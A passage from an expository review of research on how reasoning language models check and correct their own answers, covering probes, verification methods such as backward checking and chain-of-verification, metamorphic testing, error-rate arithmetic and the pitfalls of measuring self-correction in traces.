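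Neither result proves that missing knowledge is the cause, since a model might also favour a familiar style of writing. But the same gap in knowledge could plausibly affect both an answer and its check, given how models tend to check. *S²R* (2025) found that existing models, when asked to verify an answer, mostly solve the problem again and compare the results. If the second attempt involves the same misconception, it will often reach the same wrong answer, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

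### Information that the model does not use

A model might also contain information that an answer is wrong and still fail to act on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information in six open-weight reasoning models. They divided each trace at words such as "wait" and "double-check", had another model mark the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong, and recorded the reasoning model's activations at the end of the piece. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these activations whether the answer was right. Other probes instead predict which answer the model will give.

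The probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On mathematics problems the probes scored well above that, and the probe for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe for an ordinary chat model did much worse than the probe for a reasoning model built on the same base model. The probes were also less reliable on kinds of problems they had not been trained on. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.82 on similar problems but 0.56 on logic puzzles.

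Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop traces early. When they ended each trace as soon as the probe rated an answer at least 85% likely to be right, the 8-billion-parameter model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but do not make full use of that information.

This is good evidence that models keep working after reaching a right answer, but weaker evidence about why they miss errors. The experiment did not test whether a low score from the probe could make the model fix a wrong answer. The probe may also be detecting how hard a problem is, as well as or instead of whether the answer is correct, since models get more hard problems wrong. In one test, it predicted with some success whether an answer would be right after only a tenth of the text leading up to it, which would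 be unsurprising if it were partly detecting difficulty. The researchers also trained the probe with an answer key, which the model does not have while answering.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete account of how a model could compute a result without using it. The study tested whether four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, could classify short solutions as valid or invalid. Each solution added two single-digit numbers. Some contained a wrong sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16. Others had the right sum but gave a different number as the answer.

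A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The researchers used a fast approximation of swapping activations between runs with and without an error to find which connections affected the model's verdict. The verdict depended largely on what they call consistency heads, components in the lower and middle layers that compare whether the numbers in the solution match. If the solution says 5 + 8 = 16 and then concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the two numbers match, so this comparison doesn't reveal the error.

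The models did most of the addition in higher layers, after the components that check validity had run. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from the higher layers back into lower ones, the models became much better at detecting the errors. So the models computed the correct sum, but too late for the check to use it.

These models gave a verdict without writing any working. A reasoning model can write "5 + 8 = 13" as part of a check, which puts the result in its input, where even the lowest layers can use it. Writing out a check might avoid this problem, but only if the model recalculates the sum. If it copies "16" from the earlier line instead, the numbers will agree and the error will remain.

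### When something points to the error

If finding the error is the main difficulty, a pointer to it should help, such as a disagreement between several answers to the same question. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and judge each one up to 50 times. If the best-scoring solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, found where they diverged, and decided which was right at that point. The table gives the number of problems answered correctly.

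| Problems | Single answer | Majority vote of 200 | Judged separately | Judged and compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one gave the right answer, 601. The model judged the right solution correct in 98% of its verdicts, compared with 36% for that wrong answer. The model did well at judging its own work here, though it took a great many verdicts.

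The comparison itself added one to ten correct answers per set. It helped most on MATH, where judging each solution separately did slightly worse than a majority vote because the model approved too many solutions. This is still intrinsic self-correction by the definition used here, since it used no answer key or outside tool. But the comparison shows the model a specific line on which two attempts disagree, which a single trace cannot do. It cannot help when all the attempts make the same mistake. Not every model can use the disagreement to find the correct solution. On the researchers' set of hard cases, GPT-4o picked the correct solution from a pair only 43.2% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while o1-preview did so 84.5% of the time.

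The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak solutions early cut that to about $200, and using a cheaper model as the judge cut it to $12.

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used an outside checker instead. While a model writes its solution, a program picks out each completed equation and evaluates both sides numerically. If the two values differ, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the faulty step and inserts a message that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct". The message gives both values but not the right derivation, and the model continues from there.

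On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The answers were only 6–7% longer on average. Almost all of the improvement came from answers in which the program had found a false equation, and accuracy on those answers rose by 6 to 10 points.

The program found a fault in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It checks each equation on its own, so it cannot detect a misread question, a bad strategy or a false premise followed by correct calculation. It can also reject an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions.

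When the program found a fault in a wrong answer and pointed it out, models then reached the right answer only 21% to 51% of the time, and they would probably have solved some of those problems on another attempt anyway. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved in one to three of four other attempts, so pointing out the fault helped most where the model could already solve the problem but did so unreliably. Elimelech and colleagues found limited improvement on problems that a model had failed in all four other attempts, as one would expect if the model lacked the knowledge to replace the faulty step.

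## Redoing the work versus checking it another way

After writing "let me double-check", a model can do very different kinds of work, some of which could never reveal the mistake that was made. In the invented trace for 17 × 24, the slip 17 × 4 = 58 led to the answer 398. The table shows how several kinds of check would handle that answer.

| Kind of check | Applied to 398 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
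| Restating the answer | "Yes, 398" | Passes |
| Recomputing by the same route | 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 again | Passes if the model writes 58 again, fails if it writes 68 |
| Substituting the answer into the conditions | 398 ÷ 17 is 23, remainder 7, when it should be 24 | Fails |
| Using a second method | 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408 | Fails |
| Testing a property: last digit | The product must end in 8 | Passes |
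| Testing a property: casting out nines | The digits must reduce to 3 but reduce to 2 | Fails |

Casting out nines compares remainders after division by 9. Adding up a number's digits until only one digit is left gives the remainder (a final 9 counts as 0). For 17 × 24, 17 reduces to 8 and 24 reduces to 6. The product of 8 and 6 is 48, which reduces to 12 and then to 3, so the right answer must also reduce to 3. But 398 reduces to 20 and then to 2, so it must be wrong.

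This test misses any error that is a multiple of 9, such as writing 480 for 408. The last-digit test misses any error that is a multiple of 10, such as writing 398 for 408. A wrong answer that passes both tests must therefore be off by a multiple of 90.

Two other checks are better suited to general claims than to a single product. One is to test a formula on small cases that are easy to work out by hand. The other is to search for a counterexample by trying the cases most likely to break the claim, such as zero or a negative number. A single failure refutes the claim, but no number of successes can prove it if it covers infinitely many cases.

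### Errors that repeat

A check can involve a lot of work and still be nearly useless if it repeats the original error. Suppose a model solves 1,000 problems and gets 100 wrong. It then rechecks every result and wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. The table compares a recheck that repeats 80% of the errors with one that repeats 10%.

| | Repeats 80% of errors | Repeats 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
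| Right results confirmed | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong results confirmed | 80 | 10 |
| Share of confirmed results that are wrong | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Right results rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong results rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Share of rejected results that are wrong | 31% | 67% |

In general, if e is the share of first results that are wrong, s the share of errors that the recheck repeats, and f the share of right results that it wrongly rejects, then

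share of confirmed results that are wrong = es ÷ [es + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Here s is one minus the check's sensitivity. Without any check, 10% of the results would be wrong. The recheck that repeats most errors confirms 935 of the 1,000 results, but 8.6% of those are still wrong, so the high confirmation rate is less reassuring than it looks. Its rejections are also less useful, because more than two thirds are false alarms.

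Whether further rechecks help depends on why the errors repeat. If every error had an independent 80% chance of recurring each time, only about 11 of the 100 would remain undetected after ten rechecks, although those rechecks would also reject about 40% of the right results at least once. If instead 80 of the errors came from a misconception that recurs every time and the other 20 were slips that never recur, the first recheck would find the 20 slips and the next nine would find no more errors.

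Redoing a calculation helps catch random slips, such as a miscopied digit or a lost minus sign. Even a small change of method helps, such as adding a column of figures from the bottom up instead of from the top down. Majority voting also works best when mistakes are random, because the wrong answers then differ from one another while the right ones agree. It fails when errors are systematic, as on a competition problem where 124 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer.

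### What models do when asked to verify

Models asked to verify an answer mostly solve the problem again. *S²R* compared this with checks that examine the answer without re-solving the problem, which it calls "confirmative" whether or not the answer changes. It tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 competition problems.

| Model | Kind of check | All verdicts that were right | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers rejected |
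|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Re-solving | 80.1 | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not re-solving | 65.7 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Re-solving | 73.3 | 90.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Not re-solving | 58.3 | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Re-solving | 77.3 | 91.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Not re-solving | 61.6 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Re-solving was 14 to 16 points more accurate overall, but it was biased towards accepting the answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accepted 91.2% of the right first answers and caught only 56.7% of the wrong ones. *S²R* suggests that the existing solution influences a model more when it re-solves the problem. The overall accuracy also includes checks of later attempts. For checks without re-solving, it is lower than the accuracy on either right or wrong first answers, so the later checks must have been much less accurate.

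Checks that don't re-solve the problem catch more errors but also reject more right answers, and it isn't obvious which effect matters more. If 10% of first answers are wrong, the formula above suggests that switching to them would lower the share of confirmed answers that are wrong from 5.0% to 4.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 4.0% to 3.0% for Llama, but raise it from 3.9% to 4.2% for Qwen2-7B. A different kind of check is worth using only if the model can do it competently, and these small models were only moderately good at it.

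*S²R* also counted how many of 100 checks avoided re-solving the problem, first with an ordinary request to verify and then with an instruction to use other methods instead of solving step by step.

| Model | Ordinary request | Told not to re-solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 44 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 32 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 37 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 50 |

The instruction helped every model, but between 39 and 56 of the 100 checks still failed to follow it. A likely reason is that developers train models much more on solving problems than on testing a given answer. The habit appears in the ordinary chat models and in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model.

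### Working backwards from the answer

One way to keep a model from simply re-solving a problem is to change what it has to find. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) treat the model's answer as known, hide one of the numbers in the question, and ask the model to find that number. Suppose the question is how many more apples Jackie has than Adam, when Jackie has 10 and Adam has 8, and the model proposes 18 and 2 as candidate answers. To test 18, they replace Jackie's 10 with X, add the statement "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam", and ask for X. The model should get 26, which doesn't match the original 10, so 18 fails. The same test with 2 gives 10, so 2 passes.

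In the full method, the model generates five candidate answers, and the researchers hide each number in the question in turn and repeat the test ten times. They choose the candidate from which the model most often recovers the hidden numbers. The researchers hide every number in turn because some have no effect on the answer. For example, if a question asks only about weekend pay, nobody can recover the hours worked on Friday from the answer.

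Backward verification raised the GSM8K accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 period, from 60.8% to 65.1%. But the 60.8% comes from a single answer per question, and backward verification uses many more calls to the model. Majority voting alone reached 78.0%. Using backward verification to choose between the two most common answers raised that to only 78.3%, or about four more questions answered correctly.

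Weng and colleagues also looked at questions where the candidates included one right answer and at least one wrong one. On GSM8K, backward verification picked the right candidate 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% expected from a random choice and 53.4% accuracy for the model's ordinary answer. On MultiArith, which has simpler problems, the figures were 89.0%, 45.6% and 71.2%. The checks therefore gave information about which answer was right, but on the harder problems a vote already provides most of that information.

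The method helped less on questions with no suitable number to hide, where the researchers instead asked whether all the statements were true together. It could also reduce accuracy in smaller models. The model can make a mistake when it rewrites the question and answer as a statement. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) avoids that step by using a fixed template, and combines the backward test with evidence from solving the question in the ordinary way.

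Working backwards helps catch calculation mistakes, but it helps much less when the model has misunderstood the question, because the check can repeat the misunderstanding. A model that misreads "how many more" as a request for the total will add 10 and 8 and answer 18. If it misreads the phrase the same way in the backward question, it will solve X + 8 = 18, recover 10, and confirm the wrong answer.

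### Keeping the draft out of sight

Another approach keeps the model from seeing its first answer while it checks. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) applies this to factual claims. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, one question might be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model answers "Chicago" and removes her from the list.

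The researchers varied what the model could see while answering the questions. The table gives results for Llama 65B, an open-weight model without chat training. The two list columns show the percentage of listed items that were correct, and the last column is an automatic score for factual accuracy in biographies.

| Version | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
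|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Questions answered together, draft hidden | 36 | 21 | not tested |
| Each question answered separately, draft hidden | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Checking helped even when the model could see the draft, but hiding the draft helped more. Answering each checking question separately gave no consistent further improvement, and with only 55 or 56 questions in each list task, the small differences could be due to chance. The largest improvement for biographies came from using a separate prompt to check whether each answer agreed with the draft. This suggests that the model needs both an independent result and a proper comparison of that result with the original.

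The gains on lists came from deleting names, and some of the deleted names were right. With the version of the method that did best on Wikidata, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, although only about 17% of the names in its first lists were right. When asked separately, the model could evidently give correct answers about many of the facts that its lists got wrong.

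The wording of the questions also mattered. When the model answered each question separately, 22% of the items in its lists on the Wikipedia task were correct with open questions, compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the claim from the draft, which partly defeats the purpose of hiding the draft. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether the claim was true or false.

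Everything a model writes within a single reasoning trace stays in its input, so it cannot check a draft there without the draft in view. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to carry out a similar check inside one trace. The model answers a factual question, writes and answers a second question that tests this answer, answers the original question again, and judges whether the results agree. Changing the wording may make the model less likely to repeat its first answer, but it can still copy that answer from the trace.

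### Changing the question

These checks all test an answer to the original question. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) instead changes the question and tests whether the method in the trace still predicts the model's answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and use it when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how the output should change when the input does.

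Hegde leaves the original question because many wrong traces contain no false statement to find. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 72% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions wrong, and in 67.1% of the wrong traces every equation was true. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. A program that checks each equation would find no error, but the model had no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten.

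To test such a trace, Hegde's software turns it into a formula in which the numbers from the question are variables. It then changes one number, calculates the formula's answer, and asks the model the changed question. With a price of $5, the formula for the duck trace gave $205, but the model answered $450. With 32 eggs, the formula gave $178 and the model answered $72. The method in the trace evidently didn't describe how the model would solve similar questions, so the result is evidence against the trace. A program makes the comparison, so this isn't strictly intrinsic self-correction, but it uses no answer key.

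A usable test existed for 71.0% of the questions. Of these, the table covers the 847 where the software could also read an answer from the first trace.

| Outcome of the test | Right traces | Wrong traces | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction matched | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Prediction did not match | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

A match nearly doubled the chance that a trace was right. A mismatch is weaker evidence, since 45.5% of the right traces also failed the check. The model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly, so a mismatch often meant it got the changed question wrong. In the duck example, both of its new answers were wrong.

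The metamorphic test flagged 78% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly, its lowest rate for any type of error. An automatic detector based on the trace alone flagged only 12% of them, a lower rate than the 18.3% of right traces it flagged. The metamorphic test cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats on the changed question, because the model's answer then matches the formula's prediction exactly. This happened with 40 of the 180 wrong-plan traces. A stronger model might answer changed questions more reliably, which would reduce false alarms, but its remaining errors might also be more consistent and therefore harder to detect this way.

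Even so, none of Hegde's methods significantly improved accuracy. The best raised the number of right answers from 367 to 382 out of 1,319 (p = 0.091). The main obstacle was what happened after an error came to light. When the detector based on the trace alone flagged 540 answers for another attempt, the repair rate was 12.3% and the break rate was 74.6%. A retry at these rates helps only if more than

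74.6 ÷ (12.3 + 74.6) = 85.9%

of the flagged answers are wrong. The actual share was 87.6%, which gave a net gain of just eight questions. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained about 66, or five percentage points. These numbers come from one weak model released in 2023, and a model that can usually solve a problem on a second attempt would benefit much more from a good check.

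### Separate routes and negative controls in practice

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) reports a mathematics project that used several of these checks together. Anthropic's Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, who had taken a single university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems, ran the computations and insisted on checks. The rule was to compare each result as early as possible with a value already known by independent means. Agreement between two constructions that shared the same assumptions didn't count as a check.

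One of the solved problems concerns Chomp, a game played on a rectangular grid. A player picks a square and removes it along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The challenge was to find a grid with at least three winning first moves, and Claude's program found one with 10 rows and 42 columns. Padhi first checked that the programs reproduced published results, including an 8 × 10 grid with two winning moves. A search of a different set of positions and a separately written program then both confirmed the new result. Bugs would be unlikely to make two separately written programs find the same three moves, though a misunderstanding of the rules could affect both. The match with published results makes such a misunderstanding much less likely too.

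Padhi also used negative controls, versions of a test that should fail. One formula for counting permutations had a part that handled exceptions at certain positions. Padhi compared the formula with direct counts, then repeated the comparison without that part. The shortened formula gave wrong counts exactly where such exceptions existed, so that part was needed to match the direct counts. Likewise, if a model would write "let me double-check, yes" in its reasoning trace as readily after 398 as after 408, the phrase is no evidence for either answer.

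Tests on small cases proved less reliable. For Chomp positions with three rows of b squares above a column of q single squares, the formula q = 2b − 3 correctly gave, for b = 2 to 6, the value of q at which the player to move loses. At b = 7 it predicts 11, but the true value is 12. A similar formula for four rows also worked five times and failed on the sixth. In another part of the project, a programming error corrupted a sequence only after about the 104th term, so tests on small values could not have found it.

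Padhi writes that comparison with an independently known value revealed every error on the project's published list, and that inspection revealed none. This is limited evidence, because an error that no comparison revealed wouldn't be on the list. The project also had no control group, and the computations gave Claude outside feedback that a model doesn't have while writing an ordinary trace. Claude could design good checks, including the negative controls, when Padhi directed it to. Without that direction, it presented patterns that had held for five values as confidently as identities verified by algebra.

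## How self-correction inside a trace is measured

Before researchers can judge the checks in a reasoning trace, they have to find them. Here is an invented trace for 17 × 24 in which the model does catch its slip:

> 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. So the answer is 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408. Let me double-check: 340 + 68 = 408. The answer is 408.

### Methods that use only the text

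The easiest method is to count words such as "wait" and "double-check". In this trace, the count would treat two such words alike, although one introduces a real correction and the other a sum that could hardly have failed. The count also depends on things unrelated to the problem. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model continued the same nearly finished traces with different amounts of extra text in the prompt. With about 16,000 extra tokens, the share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share in which the model ended its reasoning rose from 21% to 46%.

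Kang and colleagues compared neighbouring candidate answers instead. They used a language model to extract every line that gives an answer or is one trivial step away from it. The answers extracted from the invented trace are 398, 408, 408 and 408, which count as one corrective passage and two confirmatory ones. The last passage only restates the answer without checking it. Kang and colleagues instructed the extractor to record such restatements, which inflates the confirmatory count. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 extracted answers, but this figure doesn't cover answers the extractor missed.

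Extraction also misses any correction made before the first candidate answer. If the model had changed 58 to 68 before adding, the extractor would have recorded 408 as a correct first answer and missed the correction. Such corrections are common. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had language models divide 1,260 traces into small steps and label the links between them. The traces averaged 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of a whole answer. Of the steps that the reasoning model explicitly corrected, a judge model rated 64% as already right before the correction and 84% as right after it.

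A judge model can also label whole passages, but the labels depend heavily on its instructions. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for "reasoning shifts", which require both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan. They told GPT-4o to be conservative because such events are rare. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that take images as well as text, and told GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". These instructions bias the counts in opposite directions, down in the first study and up in the second. Wu and colleagues also report how often responses with the label were right, but this does not measure whether the check improved the answer.

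The set of labels matters too. The prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sensibly requires that a step's purpose be to evaluate an earlier result. But its labels are successful repair, unsuccessful repair, strategy exploration and "unable to classify". None is specifically for a sound test that a correct result passes.

These judges have often had little validation. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time. The researchers also had people read 100 responses that contained none of the cue words. The readers found no shifts, but zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. On the same mathematics problems, the full procedure found shifts in only 2.65% of traces, so it could be missing as many as it finds.

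### Methods that use the model itself

In forced answering, software cuts the trace at some point, closes the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at successive points shows how early the model would give its final answer. In the invented trace, a model cut off after "17 × 4 = 58" would probably answer 398. If it answered 408, the correct answer, it would have fixed the error without the written correction.

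Kang and colleagues cut traces at a candidate answer in this way, and the model gave a different answer less than 0.5% of the time. However, they had first selected traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times, so a different answer was unlikely from the start. An interrupted trace can also be quite unlike anything the model would write, especially if the cut falls mid-step, so a poor answer may reflect the interruption. Even without these problems, the method shows only which answer the model would give at that point, not whether the text that followed could have caught an error.

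Another approach is to alter or delete a step and let the model continue. If changing 340 to 350 changes the final answer from 408 to 418, the step mattered. If the answer remains 408, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the false number and corrected it. The test therefore cannot distinguish self-correction, the ability under study, from an unused step. Deletion has a similar weakness when two steps carry the same information, because removing either one alone does not change the answer.

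A less disruptive version, called Thought Anchors, hides one step from the model's later computation and measures how much the probabilities of later tokens change. Lee and colleagues compared its scores with the links between steps that a reader would see in the text. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME problems, the scores predicted those links little better than assuming that each step depends on the nearest earlier ones.

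Researchers can also read the model's activations with a trained probe or the "logit lens", which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they make most likely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens at the end of each step to estimate the probability of the right answer, and treated the model as committed once this passed 30%. The measure cannot show a model settling on a wrong answer or moving from one wrong answer to another, which is a serious gap for studying self-correction, since self-correction matters only when the model is wrong.

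Li and colleagues report that the committed answer never changed during the steps they classed as continuing after commitment. They had defined these steps by a signal that hardly moved, so the result largely follows from the definition. A better test replaced the text of such steps with unrelated text. This changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

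Agreement among text-only judges is weak evidence that they are right. Three judge models given only the traces agreed well with one another, and assigned 82% of the cases to a category in which the model settles on its answer before stating it. That category made up only 1.4% of what the activation-based detector found.

### Why an unchanged answer is weak evidence

All these methods can show that a passage left the answer unchanged, but a good test also leaves a right answer unchanged. Judging a check requires knowing its sensitivity, the probability that it would find an error if there were one. Traces in which the work was right contain no direct information about this probability. If a model writes 1,000 traces with one check in each, and its answer before the check is right in 850 of them, the direct information about sensitivity comes from the other 150.

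| | Right after the check | Wrong after the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 845 | 5 | 850 |
| Wrong before the check | 20 | 130 | 150 |

The repair rate, which is the share of wrong answers that get corrected, is more informative than the share of checks that leave correctness unchanged. Here, 25 of the 1,000 checks change whether the answer is right, so 97.5% leave correctness unchanged. That share would still be 85% for a perfect checker that repaired all 150 wrong answers and left the other 850 alone. Its repair rate would be 100%, compared with 20 out of 150, or 13%, here. The break rate, which is the share of right answers that become wrong, is 5 out of 850, or 0.6%. These checks do little damage, but they leave most errors in place.

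The share of checks that change whether an answer is correct also depends on the problems. If the same model with the same two rates started with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, it would repair about 67 and break about 3. Then 7% of the checks would change correctness, nearly three times the earlier share, though the checks are no better.

The repair rate differs from sensitivity because the model has to fix an error after finding it. If the checks found 40 of the 150 errors and the model fixed half of those, their sensitivity would be 27% and the repair rate 13%. The repair rate can also be too high, since a model may switch to the right answer by luck without having found an error. It is also imprecise, because it is calculated from only the wrong answers, which are a small part of the data. With 150 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for a repair rate of 13% runs from roughly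 9% to 20%.

The measured rate of self-correction also depends on whether researchers count candidate answers or whole traces. Kang and colleagues calculate the probability that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one. If a model states a wrong answer five times and then corrects it, this measure gives four failures and one success, or 20%. Counting by trace gives one success and no failures, or 100%.

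### What can distort the comparison

Many studies compare traces that contain reconsideration with traces that don't, but hard problems cause both reconsideration and wrong answers. For example, a model might get 90% of 500 easy problems right and 20% of 500 hard ones, and reconsider on 10% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones. Even if reconsidering has no effect, the traces with reconsideration will be right 32% of the time and the others 65%. Reconsidering appears to halve accuracy only because it happens mostly on hard problems.

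Pooling different tasks makes this bias worse. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's pooled comparison, about 83% of the traces with a shift came from a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, traces with a shift were 18 percentage points less accurate, but the gap fell to about 8 points in a regression that compared attempts at the same problem. Some bias probably remains in that regression, because the model is more likely to reconsider an attempt that has already gone wrong.

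The prompt can produce the behaviour that the researcher means to observe. In the same study, shifts under the mathematics and crossword prompts are hard to call spontaneous. The mathematics prompt told the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, and to finish by verifying the result. The crossword prompt supplied the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider" for use when a check failed.

The mathematics prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens. That may suit a small model trained to write short traces, but the researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 with matching prompts, and it scored only about 53% on MATH-500. Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% on the same benchmark for a later version of R1, which averaged 2,241 tokens before its first candidate answer and nearly as many after it. The difference between versions is unlikely to explain such a gap. The token limit probably kept R1 from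 working normally, although strict matching of answers may also have lowered its score. In addition, the judge saw at most 4,096 characters of any trace, or about 1,000 tokens of ordinary English, so it would miss a correction late in a long trace.

Knowing the right answer can bias a judge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested this with solutions to physics questions that contained the models' own errors rather than inserted ones. Seven judge models saw the same solution with different reference answers, each presented as certified. The rate at which they flagged the solution fell by about 66 percentage points when the reference matched a wrong conclusion and rose by 58 points when it contradicted a right one. A judge that knows the answer may therefore call a check sound because the result is right, whatever the check contains.

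The right answer can also influence where a trace is stopped, as it did in the early review experiments that relied on an answer key. Ending each of the 1,000 invented traces at the first right answer would remove the five breaks and raise the score from 865 to 870. Li and colleagues' cutting experiment has a subtler version of this problem. Cutting a trace at a step classed as continuing after commitment gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step, but they chose those steps using the estimated probability of the right answer. This may have favoured points where the model was already about to answer correctly.

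Wu and colleagues used the answer key more openly. When a model had selected a wrong response, they searched its other responses for a correct one that contained an "aha moment". For their strongest model, they found such a response in 19.5% of these cases. The model could not have selected responses this way itself, because it had no answer key.

### A better experiment

A check adds text to a trace, so any benefit might come from the extra text rather than the checking. The simplest way to test for this is to include a control in which the model continues without being asked to check. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) includes such a control. Qwen3-14B received traces that no longer matched the evidence in its prompt. It gave the answer that the trace supported 73.6% of the time when told to verify the trace and 72.2% of the time when it simply continued, so the instruction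 had no measurable effect. Having the model reason afresh worked much better. It then followed the current evidence in 86.6% of cases, though it used nearly twice as many tokens. The experimenters created these mismatches, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did use the model's own errors. In one experiment, they had it answer each question a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, and counted changes in both directions. From their mathematics counts, the repair rate and the break rate both work out at about 23%. Accuracy rose because about two thirds of the first answers were wrong, and not because the model was better at changing wrong answers than right ones. Their main comparison was with the first pass alone, which used only half as much computation, so it can't separate the instruction from the effect of a second attempt.

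The best design would combine errors that the model made itself, separate repair and break rates, and a control continuation of equal length. Researchers would collect traces written under a prompt that doesn't mention checking, with enough room to finish. They would cut each trace just before a check begins and have the model continue from there many times. The model would be free to write the check in half of the continuations. In the other half, it would get the same number of tokens, but software would block the phrases that introduce checks. The researchers would use the answer key only afterwards, to sort the results by whether the trace was right or wrong at the cut. If checking works, the repair rate should be higher when the model is free to check, and any rise in the break rate should be too small to cancel the gain.

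A model might still check its work without using any of the blocked phrases, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. A second control could use the same number of tokens for a fresh attempt at the problem. Each group would also need more than 500 wrong answers from different problems to distinguish a repair rate of 13% from one of 8% with reasonable confidence. For a model that is right 85% of the time, that means about 3,500 traces per group, most of which would contribute only to the break rate.

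## How often a check changes the answer

Kang and colleagues counted how often reasoning models change an answer after writing one down. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, four at each of 83 problems from the easier AMC competition, and one at each of 675 Olympiad Bench and 500 MATH500 problems. A language model extracted the candidate answers from the traces, and a program marked each one right or wrong.

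Each passage between two neighbouring candidate answers then belongs to one of five types, shown here with invented answers to 17 × 24.

| Before | After | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 408, then 408 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 398, then 398 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | 398, then 408 | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 398, then 418 | Neither |
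| Right | Wrong | 408, then 398 | Neither |

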